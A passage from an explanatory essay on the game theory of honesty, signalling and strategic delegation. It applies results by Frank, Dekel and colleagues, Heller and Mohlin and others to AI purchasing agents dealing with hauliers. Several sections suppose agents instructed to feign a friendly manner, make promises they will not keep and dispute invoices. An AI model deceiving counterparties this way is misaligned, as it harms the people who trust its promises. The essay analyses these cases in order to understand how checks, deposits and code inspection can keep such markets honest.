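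Costly checking prevents this collapse. When *h* is 0.7, a cooperator who pays 1 to check earns 3, compared with 2.8 from trading without checking and 2.4 from staying out. Cooperators therefore stay, and defectors, who can now earn only 2, have a reason to leave. If all the defectors left, cooperators would stop checking and some defectors would return, so the market would not stay honest, but it would not empty. Checking has this effect as long as it costs less than 1.6, because a cooperator who paid more than that would earn more outside.

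Cooperators leave this market first, as owners of sound cars do in the used-car market, but for a different reason. The owner of a sound car has something better to keep, whereas staying out is worth the same 2.4 to everybody in this example. Cooperators leave because they get less from trading than defectors do, since they keep their word to people who break theirs. The owner of a fair-dealing purchasing agent may therefore be the first to withdraw it, even if the agent is worth no more than a dishonest one when neither is making deals. Cooperators are also cheated in many deals before they give up, whereas nobody in Akerlof's example buys a bad car.

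An outside option can also help cooperators. Beraldo and Sugden, in *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation*, model anonymous encounters in a large population in which people may decline to take part. They find that cooperation can persist because the option of staying out holds down the frequency of cheating. Unlike in the example above, the payoff from mutual cooperation in their model varies and is sometimes higher than what a cheat would gain by exploiting a cooperator. When cheating always yields 2 more than honesty, as it does above, staying out protects cooperators from further losses but cannot make honesty the better choice within the market.

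### How accurate the signals have to be

Frank thinks people check one another's honesty mostly by looking and listening. The signals he lists are posture, breathing rate, the pitch and timbre of the voice, sweating, tension in the facial muscles, expression and eye movements. They are informative because people have limited control over them. A blush is embarrassing when it gives away a lie, but people who are known to blush have an advantage when they need others to trust them. Frank does not claim that these signals are always reliable, but says that being right part of the time is often enough. He compares them with a forecast of a 20% chance of rain, which is useful to someone planning a day outdoors.

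The payoffs above determine how accurate impressions must be for cooperators to do as well as defectors. Suppose that checking is free but fallible. Everyone looks either honest or dishonest, and this impression is equally likely to be right for both types. People who look honest deal only with one another, so those who look dishonest must also deal with one another. If half the population are cooperators and impressions are right 80% of the time, cooperators earn 2.72 on average and defectors earn 3.28. If impressions are right 90% of the time, cooperators earn 3.28 and defectors earn 2.72. The two types earn the same when impressions are right about 85% of the time.

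At 90% accuracy, the population settles at about 83% cooperators, because defectors do well again once they are rare. But if cooperators start out below about 17%, they die out even with signals this accurate, because more than a third of the people who look honest are then defectors the signals missed, and a cooperator earns nothing from them. So "right part of the time" is too weak a requirement, at least for this game, because a signal much better than guesswork can still leave honest people worse off than cheats.

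Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, ran an experiment that fits the model closely, because its payoffs in real dollars were exactly half of those above. Students got to know one another in groups of three, then went to separate rooms, where each chose whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the other two. The researchers paid each student a single sum that combined the results of both games with a randomly drawn amount, so nobody could work out what a partner had done. Some groups had up to ten minutes together and others up to 30, but neither kind could make promises about their choices. A third kind could promise to cooperate, though they knew the promises could not be enforced.

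Students who cared only about money would all have defected. In the 267 games, economics students defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. When the students could make promises, the rates fell to 28.6% and 25.9%. Compared with a short meeting, a longer meeting without promises lowered the probability of defection by about 9 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The version with promises lowered it by 33 points. Promises evidently had a large effect on what people did, even though they cost nothing and nobody could enforce them.

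The results also give some support to the idea of a stable disposition. Of the 267 students, 207 (78%) treated both partners the same way, whereas only about half would have done so if their two choices had been independent. Part of this consistency comes from the set-up, since each student met both partners for the same length of time and under the same rules about promises, so the 78% figure overstates the effect of character.

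These defection rates don't show whether people expected their partners to defect. In a related experiment, the same three researchers asked players to predict their partners' choices after a conversation of up to half an hour. The predictions were better than chance but often wrong, and by the arithmetic above, they may not have been accurate enough.

### Experiments and arguments against readable dispositions

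People who choose partners on sight can do worse than if they chose at random. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell seated students in two groups of seven, in full view of each other. The students first played five rounds with anonymous partners, which measured how often each student cooperated. They then chose partners from the other group under several rules, without learning how anyone had played.

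Students tended to pick the defectors, although Myagkov and Orbell had expected choices to be random with respect to honesty. The first run surprised them enough that they repeated the experiment with a new class. When choice was free, students who had never cooperated went unchosen 7% of the time in the first run and 8% in the second, compared with 23% and 21% for the most cooperative students. In an auction for partners, students also tended to bid more for those who had never cooperated. The evidence on the most cooperative group is thin, because only 13 of 132 students in the first run and 14 of 102 in the second had cooperated in more than two of the five opening rounds. The students were also judging people across a room, whereas Frank and his colleagues' subjects had up to half an hour to get to know two partners. Even so, the results suggest that the partners people prefer can be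 the less honest ones.

Myagkov and Orbell explain the result with a model that sets the judge's ability to read other people's intentions against their ability to convince the judge that they will cooperate. The ability to convince can differ between liars and honest people. Defectors can have an advantage only if liars are more convincing than honest people and more skilled than the judge. The payoffs make this plausible, since a successful lie earns 6 and a truthful assurance earns 4, which gives cheats more reason to practise.

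In *Why do people cooperate?*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (2006) rejects the idea that people can read one another's dispositions. He calls this idea the Transparent Disposition Fallacy and traces it through Frank and the philosopher David Gauthier back to Charles Darwin, who considered it and rejected it. Binmore says that one only has to open a newspaper to read about successful deceit. Such reports show that detection is imperfect, which Frank accepts, but they do not show how often people see through lies. Frank himself describes how Hitler promised the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain in September 1938 that he would not go to war if Czechoslovakia's borders moved as he demanded. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who kept his word.

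Binmore's stronger argument is that newcomers to these experiments bring habits from everyday life, where they meet the same people again, and then learn that the game in the laboratory is different. Somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma, but in experiments on contributions to a shared fund, which have a similar structure, about 90% end up contributing nothing after enough practice. If Binmore is right, many apparent cooperators have no stable disposition to detect, and the students whom Frank and colleagues tested once with each partner never had a chance to learn. But players in the shared-fund experiments could not choose to deal only with people they trusted, and cooperation also dies out in Frank's model when people cannot do this. The decline therefore counts more against the idea that people have fixed types than against the claim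 that honest people who can find one another do well.

### Copying the signs of honesty

If looking honest is profitable, looking honest while being dishonest is even more profitable. Frank illustrates this problem with butterflies. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and predators have learned to avoid their wing markings. Viceroy butterflies have similar markings but taste less unpleasant, so they get the protection without using bodily resources to produce a foul taste. If mimics could copy the markings perfectly, instantly and without using resources, they would come to outnumber the monarchs, and predators would no longer have reason to avoid the pattern. Frank infers that where real and fake have coexisted for a long time, perfect copying must be slow or take a lot of resources.

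He applies the same reasoning to people. If the signs of emotion had become worthless, he argues, people would have stopped relying on them long ago. Genuine signs also have the advantage of coming first, because nobody can imitate a sign that does not yet mean anything. Most people despise liars and will go to some trouble to warn others about them, so even a liar who is rarely caught may not benefit overall. He expects an uneasy balance in which some people have the feelings, others fake them, and those who read the signs well do better than those who don't.

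The argument depends on copying being difficult, and it fails if defectors get modestly better at it. In the earlier example, 90% of honest people look honest and 10% of defectors do. If 20% of defectors could pass as honest and nothing else changed, there would be just one mix of types at which cooperators earn as much as defectors. Beyond 20%, cooperators earn less at every possible mix, and the population slides towards complete dishonesty, as it does when types are hidden. The signal is still informative at 20%, since an honest-looking person is more than four times as likely to be a cooperator as a defector if the two types are equally common, but it is not informative enough to outweigh the 2 that a cheat gains on every deal.

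### What an AI agent has in place of a blush

Most of the signs on Frank's list have no counterpart in an AI agent. An agent that negotiates in writing has no face, pulse or sweat. An agent that speaks has a pitch and timbre, but software generates them and its deployer can choose them. The remaining signs are matters of manner, such as courtesy, candour and apparent concern for the other side. Anthropic's employees could choose their agents' manner by asking. An agent that means to dispute every invoice can use the same friendly sentences as one that means to pay, at no extra cost and from its first day of operation.

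This is very nearly the case in which Frank expects signals to collapse. A human cheat must control a body that reacts to lying, which some people never learn to do, but the principal of a dishonest agent can make it seem honest by adding a line to its instructions. Defectors then look honest as often as cooperators do, so a friendly manner is no evidence of type. As in the case where types are hidden, cooperators lose ground whatever the mix. In terms of Myagkov and Orbell's two skills, honest and dishonest agents are equally convincing, so a counterparty can tell them apart only through its own ability to find out more, and without that ability it does no better than choosing at random.

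Promises from AI agents lose value for a similar reason. Frank and colleagues' students defected much less when they made unenforceable promises, presumably because many people dislike breaking their word. A language model may have learned a similar reluctance from human text, but a counterparty cannot rely on it, because the principal may have instructed the agent to promise whatever closes the deal.

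A trader who cannot read a partner's face can watch how the partner behaves when little is at stake. A Google DeepMind paper, *Emotions and courtship help bonded pairs cooperate, but emotional agents are vulnerable to deceit* (2023), simulates this with a model based on birds that form lasting pairs. The simulated animals keep an emotional record of how a partner has treated them, and their courtship includes social dilemmas with low stakes. Both features sustained cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random errors, and they worked best together. A haulier could similarly accept one small load before signing a year's contract. But agents that rely on such feelings are open to deceit, according to the paper. A patient cheat can pay the first small invoices promptly, and software can do this with every haulier at once.

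The other substitute is the costly checking in the model. A haulier might ask for a record of past payments, call other hauliers, or demand to see the agent's instructions. Checking an AI agent could be cheaper than checking a person, because one examination can apply to every agent running the same model with the same instructions. If many firms deploy such agents, ten hauliers could share the cost of one examination. With the payoffs above, cutting each haulier's cost from 1 to 0.1 would raise the share of cooperators from 75% to 97.5%.

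However, the model assumes that a partner's type stays the same between the check and the deal. This is reasonable for people, whose consciences change slowly if at all, and that slowness made guilt useful to them as a guarantee. But a principal can rewrite an AI agent's instructions between the haulier's inspection and the first invoice, and can give the same agent different instructions for different hauliers. The haulier then has to pay for a new check with every deal, unless an outside auditor or a technical seal can show that the agent signing the contract is the one that passed the inspection.

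## Which preferences survive when nobody can observe them

Frank's population has only two types of people, and they play only one game. Real dispositions vary more: some people are spiteful, some want equal shares and some would rather win than make money. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, let every possible preference compete in two-player games. They asked which behaviour can last when people always, never or sometimes see one another's preferences.

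### How preferences spread

In Dekel and colleagues' model, people act on their preferences over a game's outcomes. Each outcome also has a material payoff, such as money, which people may or may not care about. Preferences that lead to higher average material payoffs become more common. For example, someone with a strong sense of guilt may prefer mutual cooperation to successful cheating, although cheating earns 6 in Frank's game and mutual cooperation only 4. Guilt spreads or dies out depending on what guilty people earn, regardless of how they feel. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach, because selection acts on preferences only through the behaviour they cause.

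Players meet at random. Each sees the partner's preferences with probability *p*, the observability of types, and otherwise knows only how common each preference is in the population. Sometimes only one of the two sees the other's preferences. Each player then does what is best by their own preferences, given what they expect from the partner. Nobody can turn a partner down, so players can use what they see only by treating different partners differently.

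An outcome is stable if some mix of preferences produces it and no small group of newcomers can upset it, whatever their preferences. After the newcomers arrive, the existing population must keep behaving almost as before and the newcomers must not earn more than it does. Newcomers may earn the same, so stability concerns behaviour more than motives. For example, someone who always cheats out of spite earns the same as someone who always cheats for money, and both can persist.

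### Full observability and none

When *p* is 1, Dekel and colleagues found that a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would earn both partners more. For example, if everyone defects and earns 2, newcomers can enter who defect against the existing population but cooperate with one another. They earn 2 from everybody else and 4 from their own kind, so they spread. Economists call this a secret handshake.

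When *p* is 0, newcomers cannot recognise one another. A stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which neither player could earn more by changing only their own action. Otherwise, newcomers who cared only about money would make the more profitable change, and nobody could treat them differently. A strict equilibrium, in which any such change would lower the player's earnings, is always stable, because rare newcomers who act differently earn less in almost every match.

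Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, describes two earlier findings. Ely and Yilankaya (2001) showed that only Nash equilibria can last when types are hidden. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) concluded that selection then favours people who care only about their own material payoff, at least when interacting groups are small.

Most markets fall between the two extremes. Dekel and colleagues show that a stable outcome must still be efficient when *p* is just below 1, and must still be a Nash equilibrium when *p* is just above 0, as long as everyone takes a definite action instead of choosing at random. But an inefficient strict equilibrium that is stable when nobody can observe preferences may become unstable at any positive *p*, however small.

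### A prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game

*Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) shows how this happens in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are half of Frank's. In Frank's numbers, everyone defects and earns 2, which is a strict equilibrium and therefore stable when *p* is 0. If *p* is positive, newcomers can do better by defecting unless they see that their partner is also a newcomer. They still earn 2 against the existing population, but they earn more from one another. When two newcomers meet, both see with probability *p*², and each earns 4. With probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), only one sees and cooperates, so one earns 6 and the other nothing, an average of 3. Otherwise both defect and earn 2. The overall average is 2 + 2*p*, which is 2.02 even if people see their partners' types only 1% of the time.

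Suppose a trading site takes a deposit from both partners, and anyone who cheats a cooperating partner forfeits 3. Successful cheating then earns 3, less than the 4 from cooperating. This is a coordination game, in which it is best to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both strict equilibria. Mutual cooperation is also efficient, and Tu and Juang prove that an efficient strict equilibrium between two players is stable at every *p*. Even entirely selfish people who cannot see one another's preferences would therefore go on cooperating.

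If everyone in this second game starts out defecting, a little observability does not help. When only one of two newcomers recognises the other, they now earn 3 and 0, an average of 1.5, which is less than the 2 they would each earn if both defected. Newcomers earn 2 − *p* + 3*p*² from one another, which exceeds 2 only if *p* is above one third. The deposit therefore protects an existing cooperative market but makes an uncooperative one harder to change through recognition alone.

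Tu and Juang mainly study games between separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, where inefficient habits are harder to dislodge. In one of their examples, each side earns 5 if both follow an old convention. If both follow a new one, the first side still earns 5 but the second earns 10, and if they follow different conventions, both earn nothing. With perfect observability (*p* = 1), newcomers on both sides switch together, so the old convention is not stable. It can be stable if *p* is even slightly below 1, because newcomers on the first side gain nothing when the switch succeeds and lose 5 when a partner fails to recognise them. They therefore do worse than people who keep to the old convention. A new way of settling invoices could fail to spread for this reason, even if it would help hauliers and cost factories nothing.

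### Why nothing may be stable in between

In the prisoner's dilemma without a deposit, mutual cooperation can be stable when *p* is 1, but this requires a population of people who are content to cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate and who defect if there is any chance of being cheated. A newcomer who means to cheat, even occasionally, then meets defection from everybody and earns at most 2.

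The same people cannot keep cooperation going when *p* is below 1. Those who can't see their partner's type know that a few newcomers may be cheats, and even a tiny risk makes them defect. Cooperation therefore needs people who tolerate some risk, and newcomers can exploit that tolerance. If everyone cooperates at a 5% risk of being cheated, a newcomer who cheats one time in twenty earns 4.1 on average instead of 4, because partners who see the newcomer's type still accept the risk and cooperate. So mutual cooperation is unstable at every *p* strictly between 0 and 1, and the secret handshake makes mutual defection unstable too.

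This argument assumes that people care only about what both players do. People who also care who their partner is could trust strangers and still refuse to cooperate with anyone they recognised as an outsider. With Frank's payoffs, a constant cheat would then earn 2 from partners who see its type and 6 from the rest, an average of less than 4 if *p* is above one half. In any case, instability means only that some newcomers could gain a foothold, however slowly they spread. An advantage of 0.1 on earnings of 4 could take a long time to change a population.

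### When like meets like

So far, we have assumed that people meet at random. Hidden cooperators can survive if they meet one another more often than they would by chance, even if nobody can tell who is a cooperator. For instance, relatives and neighbours may share a disposition and deal with one another more than with strangers.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) summarises results by Alger and Weibull (2013), who measured the tendency of like to meet like with an index of assortativity, σ. For a rare type, σ is the probability that a member meets another member minus the probability that anyone else meets a member. It is 0 when pairing is random and 1 when like meets only like. Alger and Weibull found that partly moral preferences succeed under these conditions when the moral weight, κ, equals σ. People with such preferences give a weight of 1 − κ to what they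 actually earn and a weight of κ to what they would earn if their partner acted as they do.

With Frank's payoffs, cooperating with a partner who cooperates is worth 4 whatever κ is, because the partner is already doing the same. Defecting earns 6 but would earn 2 if the partner also defected, so it is worth 6(1 − κ) + 2κ, or 6 − 4κ. Cooperating is therefore better when κ is above one half. The threshold is the same if the partner defects, because cooperating is then worth 4κ and defecting is worth 2. The favoured people therefore cooperate if σ is 0.6 but defect if it is 0.4, even though they still have a conscience.

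The earnings lead to the same answer. When σ is 0.6, a rare cheat in a population of cooperators meets another cheat 60% of the time and a cooperator 40%. It earns 3.6 on average, less than a cooperator does. When σ is 0.4, the cheat earns 4.4 and spreads. At σ = 0, the condition puts no weight on morality, which agrees with Ok and Vega-Redondo's result for random pairing.

Assortativity (σ) is not high merely because most AI agents in a market run the same model. If 60% of agents are honest copies of one model and agents meet at random, honest and dishonest agents both meet an honest one about 60% of the time, so σ is 0. For σ to be positive, dishonest agents must meet each other more often than honest agents meet them. A trade association whose members deal mainly with one another might bring this about, but only if it can keep out dishonest firms, which have an incentive to join. Alger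 and Weibull take the degree of assortativity as given, so they do not address this kind of infiltration.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Gamba found another way for unselfish preferences to survive when nobody can observe them. Earlier results relied on players having correct beliefs about how others behave, which ensures that selfish people always make the most profitable choice. Gamba instead assumed that people learn only from what happens in their own games, so a wrong belief can last if their own play never tests it.

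In her example, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. If the first player stops immediately, the payoffs are 1 for the first player and 0 for the second. If the first player continues and the second stops, the payoffs are 0 and 2. If both continue, the first player can stop, for payoffs of 3 and 1, or continue, for final payoffs of 2 and 4. Altruists want the largest total, so they always continue. Selfish people believe that fewer than a third of their partners would continue, so when they move first, they stop immediately and never learn how many altruists there are.

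Let *q* be the share of altruists, and suppose each person is equally likely to move first or second. Altruists earn 3*q* on average and selfish people earn 0.5 + *q*, so altruists do better once they are more than a quarter of the population. When they are half the population, they earn 1.5 and selfish people earn 1. A selfish first player who knew the truth would continue once and then stop with 3, which would erase much of the altruists' lead.

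Similarly, a firm that demands payment in advance from every customer never learns how many would have paid on time. But firms can run trials and buy payment records, and software can easily run many trials, so the ignorance that protects Gamba's altruists may not last long.

### Types that evolve to deceive

All of these models fix observability from outside, so they cannot include mimics like Frank's viceroy butterflies. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) lets the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Each person has preferences and a level of sophistication, and higher levels take more resources. When two people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If the deception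 fails, or the two are at the same level, both see each other's preferences perfectly.

Heller and Mohlin divide the cost of each higher level by its chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level, and call the smallest result the effective cost of deception. Their main result covers nearly all games in which a player can punish a partner by holding the partner's earnings below the efficient payoff. An efficient outcome in these games is stable if the gain from cheating is smaller than the effective cost of deception, and unstable if the gain is larger.

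In Frank's game the gain from cheating is 2. If a level of sophistication that costs 0.5 deceives people a fifth of the time, its effective cost is 0.5 divided by 0.2, or 2.5, and cooperation is stable. A deceiver earns 6 in a fifth of matches and at most 4 in the rest, which leaves no more than 3.9 after the cost, less than the 4 that cooperators earn. If the same level succeeds half the time, the effective cost falls to 1, and a deceiver who earns 4 in the remaining matches is left with 4.5. The population then has no stable state. Mutual defection cannot be one, because Heller and Mohlin show that in almost all games only efficient outcomes can be stable. In any stable state, everybody has the lowest level of sophistication, so an arms race between liars and lie detectors can happen only while the population is unsettled.

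An AI agent can seem honest at almost no cost, so its effective cost of deception is also close to zero unless hardly anyone believes it. Cooperation in the plain prisoner's dilemma would then be unstable. Cooperation is stable in the game with a deposit, because cheating gains nothing there and any positive cost of deception is enough.

Two of Heller and Mohlin's assumptions may not hold for software, and dropping them could have opposite effects. Victims in their model do not learn from past lies, because different deceivers tell different stories and nobody hears more than a few similar ones. But many copies of one agent may tell a thousand hauliers the same story, and hauliers who compared notes could recognise it. Heller and Mohlin also assume that people see each other's preferences perfectly when there is no deception, and they stress that their results depend heavily on this. Tu and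 Juang report that Pardo (2017) studied the case in which players may see false preferences. If this happens often enough, every strict equilibrium is stable, including mutual defection, because newcomers can no longer rely on the signs by which they recognise one another.

### Choosing partners

Wang and Wu let people choose their partners instead of pairing them at random. An arrangement is stable when no two people would both rather leave their partners and deal with each other. If types are visible, selfish people can lose out, since two of them playing the prisoner's dilemma can only defect and earn 2. People who want the largest joint payoff can also lose out, because they consider a split of 7 and 1 as good as a split of 4 and 4, so they may stay with a partner who takes nearly everything.

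Two other kinds of preference do well. People with what Wang and Wu call morally constrained selfish preferences care first about maximizing the joint payoff and then about their own share, so they abandon greedy partners. Parochial efficient people also want the largest joint payoff, but they are satisfied only when dealing with their own type.

When types are hidden, only parochial types keep their advantage. People see public labels, such as a brand or membership, and know the mix of types under each. Someone who offers to leave their partner and cooperate with someone else who does the same may attract a cheat as well as the intended partner. This risk can keep morally constrained selfish people in a bad match. It doesn't deter parochial people, who don't care how a deal with an outsider turns out and so lose nothing by trying. Wang and Wu show that in every stable arrangement people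 pair up within their label, and that pairs play efficiently under any label that may include parochial efficient people. Parochial efficient people therefore earn at least as much on average as any rival type.

Wang and Wu's result seems to contradict Dekel and colleagues' finding that only Nash equilibria last when nobody can see types, but the choice of partners reveals information about types. Wang and Wu study the settled state and offer only an informal account of how a population might reach it. In that account, others observe who accepts a proposal and how they behave afterwards, so the labels become more precise and the sorting gradually reveals types. A group of AI agents that dealt only with its own members might cooperate this way, provided that somebody tracks conduct and members cannot sell or copy the label. Honest agents outside the group would not benefit.

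### Firms that copy profitable agents

None of this requires biological reproduction. Heller and Mohlin note that the usual equations also describe learning by imitation, in which a newcomer picks an existing member of the population to copy and is more likely to pick one who earns more. Firms would have much the same effect if they replaced agents that earn little with the kind that earns more. If they do, and their counterparties cannot see agents' types, the models predict that agents will come to act as if they cared only about their principals' earnings. This means mutual defection in the plain prisoner's dilemma, but where deposits or contracts make cheating unprofitable, selfish agents can cooperate as reliably as kind ones without anyone needing to inspect them.

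But copying an agent is less exact than inheriting a disposition. A firm may see that a rival is doing well without seeing its agent's instructions, and the rival's profits may come from its size or customers rather than its agent. Even if the firm buys the same model, it can end up with a different disposition. This makes selection slower and noisier, although a vendor that sells a ready-made agent, instructions included, removes most of the guesswork. Such copying also differs from a principal choosing a type to influence how counterparties respond.

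The results also depend on behaviour adjusting far faster than the mix of types, so that people always respond correctly to the current population. Heller and Mohlin assume this, as do most economists who use this approach. With software, the mix of types could change faster than behaviour. A firm can replace all of its purchasing agents in a day, while hauliers may need months to notice that more invoices are in dispute. Until they do, they will keep treating agents as if most were honest, and the new cheats will earn more than they would once hauliers had caught up. Firms that judge agents by the first quarter's results will copy the cheats when cheating looks most profitable.

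Finally, stability protects a population only against small groups of newcomers, but one vendor's update can change thousands of agents at once. In the game with a deposit, cooperating earns 4*x* and defecting earns 2 + *x*, where *x* is the share of agents that cooperate. Cooperating still earns more if fewer than a third of the agents switch to defecting, so those agents have a reason to switch back. Once more than a third switch, defecting earns more, and the remaining cooperators have a reason to defect too.

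## Delegates with secret, public and machine-readable instructions

A firm that writes its own agent's instructions instead of copying a rival's profitable agent can choose the agent's disposition, and may choose it for its effect on counterparties. Economists call this strategic delegation. The idea goes back at least to 1960, when Schelling described how a binding contract with a third party can strengthen a negotiator's position. How much delegation helps depends on what the other side can learn about the delegate's instructions.

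Suppose a factory and a haulier each send an agent to make a deal, with the payoffs Frank uses. Each side gets 4 if both agents cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its side gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

### Secret instructions

If the two firms deal only once and neither can see the other's instructions, the factory does better by telling its agent to defect. This earns it 2 more whether the haulier's agent cooperates or defects, and because the instruction is secret, it cannot change what the haulier's agent does. The same is true for the haulier, so both agents defect and each firm earns 2. A cooperative delegate cannot be part of an equilibrium here, because its principal could always earn more by secretly replacing it.

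Hidden types led to the same result in Frank's model, but only after cheats had spread through the population. Here it happens at once, and nobody is deceived. The haulier can work out what any factory that cares only about money will do, so it does not have to estimate how many factories are dishonest, as a buyer of used cars estimates the share of lemons. If some owners would be ashamed to cheat and others would not, the haulier is uncertain again because it cannot tell the two types apart.

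### Public instructions that bind

Suppose that both firms publish their agents' instructions and cannot change them afterwards. An instruction to cooperate unconditionally is still a mistake, because the other firm can read it, tell its own agent to defect and earn 6. A firm needs a conditional instruction, which tells its agent to cooperate if the other agent is bound to cooperate too and to defect otherwise. If both firms publish this instruction, they can earn 4 each. Neither has a reason to switch to an instruction to defect, because the other agent would then defect too and the firm would earn only 2.

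These instructions are circular if read literally, since each agent must cooperate only if the other must. A firm with a human negotiator can avoid this by publishing how it pays the negotiator. Suppose each firm promises its negotiator a bonus if both negotiators cooperate or both defect. A negotiator with this contract will defect against a rival who earns a share of the profits, because that rival is sure to defect. A firm that replaces the bonus with a share of the profits therefore earns 2, instead of the 4 it can earn when both negotiators have the bonus and cooperate.

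Two negotiators with this bonus might also both defect, since the contract rewards that equally. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved a stronger result in *Observable Contracts*. When everybody knows the delegates' contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve for one party without making another worse off, can become the only equilibrium in which no party relies on a threat it would not carry out. Mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal in this game.

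When the firms act in turn, one public instruction is enough. Suppose the haulier first collects the waste, either properly or carelessly, and the factory's agent then pays or disputes the invoice. If the agent is publicly bound to pay for proper collection and dispute anything else, the haulier earns 4 by doing the job properly and 2 by skimping. Proper collection also earns the factory 4, and the factory doesn't need to know anything about the haulier's disposition.

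Public commitments can also be used to take a larger share. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, describe a bargaining game in which a proposer offers a responder one of two ways to divide $6. The low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and the high offer reverses this. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. When they bargain for themselves, the proposer makes the low offer and the responder accepts it, since $1 is better than nothing. But if the responder publicly hires an agent who earns a fee only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, the proposer has to make the high offer. The commitment moves $4 from the proposer to the responder without creating new wealth. If the proposer had also bound itself never to make the high offer, both would get nothing.

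### When a secret contract still commits somebody

Most firms keep their negotiators' contracts private. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that outsiders cannot see can still commit a principal. He argued that it cannot, in the sense that secret delegation leaves the game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. This holds if everybody knows that some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to work in the principal's interest, and that principal and agent have the same preferences about income and effort. Outsiders can then predict what a delegate will do by asking what the principal would want.

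Katz thought that these conditions would usually fail. Contract terms meant to motivate the agent or share risk can then, as a side effect, commit the agent in its dealings with others. For example, suppose a purchasing manager finds disputing invoices so unpleasant that the factory would have to pay the manager an extra 3 to do it. The factory would gain only 2 from cheating, so it does not ask. A haulier who knows how much purchasing managers dislike disputing invoices can trust this one without seeing the contract.

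An AI agent needs no extra pay for unpleasant work, so this kind of reassurance disappears. A similar reassurance could remain if a developer had trained a model to refuse to deceive people and the factory could not easily undo the training. The haulier would then need to know which model it was dealing with and how well the training held up, but not what the factory's instructions said. Hauliers would find it harder to trust an agent that reliably did whatever its principal wanted, although such an agent would be easier to sell to factories.

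Secret contracts can also matter when the players move in turn. In Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining game, suppose hiring an agent costs the responder $1 in total, and the proposer can see that there is an agent but can't see its contract. A tough contract pays the agent only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, while a weak contract pays it for accepting either. If the proposer thinks the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough, the high offer is at least as good as the low one, because it earns a certain $1 while the low offer earns $5 at most 20% of the time. If the proposer makes the high offer, the responder keeps $4 after paying for the agent, compared with $1 from bargaining in person.

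The responder gains nothing by secretly switching to the weak contract, because the offer is always high, and tough and weak agents both accept it and collect the same fee. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a cooperative instruction lowers its principal's payoff by 2 in every deal, so the principal will drop it if instructions are secret.

The bargaining game also has an equilibrium in which the responder does not hire an agent, because the proposer would assume that the agent was weak and make the low offer. Koçkesen and Ok find this implausible, since nobody would pay an agent to accept an offer they would have accepted themselves. A proposer who meets an agent should therefore conclude that the agent's contract is tough.

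Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested a similar bargaining game with people and got the opposite result. When the responder used a delegate whose contract the proposer could not see, the responder's share fell, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Proposers who used delegates got a larger share, although their delegates could not have served as a commitment. People evidently bring their own assumptions about delegates, and whether they expect an AI agent to be soft or tough may matter more than the reason somebody hired it.

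Koçkesen (2007), in *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*, extended the theory to cases in which both sides can hire agents. He showed that secret contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game in which each player gets more than it could guarantee for itself. Some of these outcomes are better for both players than what they would reach without agents. Secret delegation can make a threat believable when nobody has to carry it out, but not a promise that costs money to keep. It therefore doesn't help the factory and the haulier, whose game has only one Nash equilibrium outcome even when they move in turn. Once the haulier has done the job properly, the factory earns 6 by disputing the invoice and 4 by paying it, so the haulier expects a dispute and does the job carelessly, and both earn 2.

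Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, found that the benefits of hidden delegation also depend on whether the game repeats, how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement, and whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions. Firms mostly control AI agents with instructions.

### Contracts that the parties can rewrite

All these commitments fail if the principal can easily change the terms later. If the proposer makes the low offer despite the tough contract, the responder and the agent could cancel the contract, accept the $1 and share it. A proposer who foresees this will make the low offer. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, show that this reasoning applies to public as well as secret contracts, as long as the contracts cover every possible outcome and the parties can renegotiate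 freely. Only outcomes that do not rely on empty threats are then possible.

They also found that a contract can sometimes survive because one party to it cannot see what happens in the game. Suppose the responder bargains in person but has promised to pay an outsider a fee for accepting any offer, high or low, and the fee is large enough that only the high offer is worth accepting. If the proposer makes the low offer, the responder will ask the outsider to waive the fee. The outsider cannot see which offer the proposer made and may suspect it was the high one, so has reason to refuse. This preserves the commitment in one of their example games but not in another.

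A firm that uses an AI agent can usually rewrite the agent's instructions without anyone's agreement, so publishing them does not make them binding. They become binding only if someone else holds them and refuses to change them, or if a technical lock prevents changes.

### Programs that read each other

Software can also hand over its complete instructions and read the other side's before acting, which would be hard for human negotiators. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this possibility in 2004, using a game in which each principal submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code, and then both act. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither principal could earn more by submitting a different one while the other's stayed the same.

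*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) summarises Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma in a few lines of code. The program cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If the factory and the haulier both submit this program, each earns 4. If only the haulier submits it, the haulier's program defects, so the factory earns 2 if its own program defects and nothing if it cooperates. The program avoids the circularity of "cooperate if the other is bound to" because it compares source code and does not have to predict what the other program will do.

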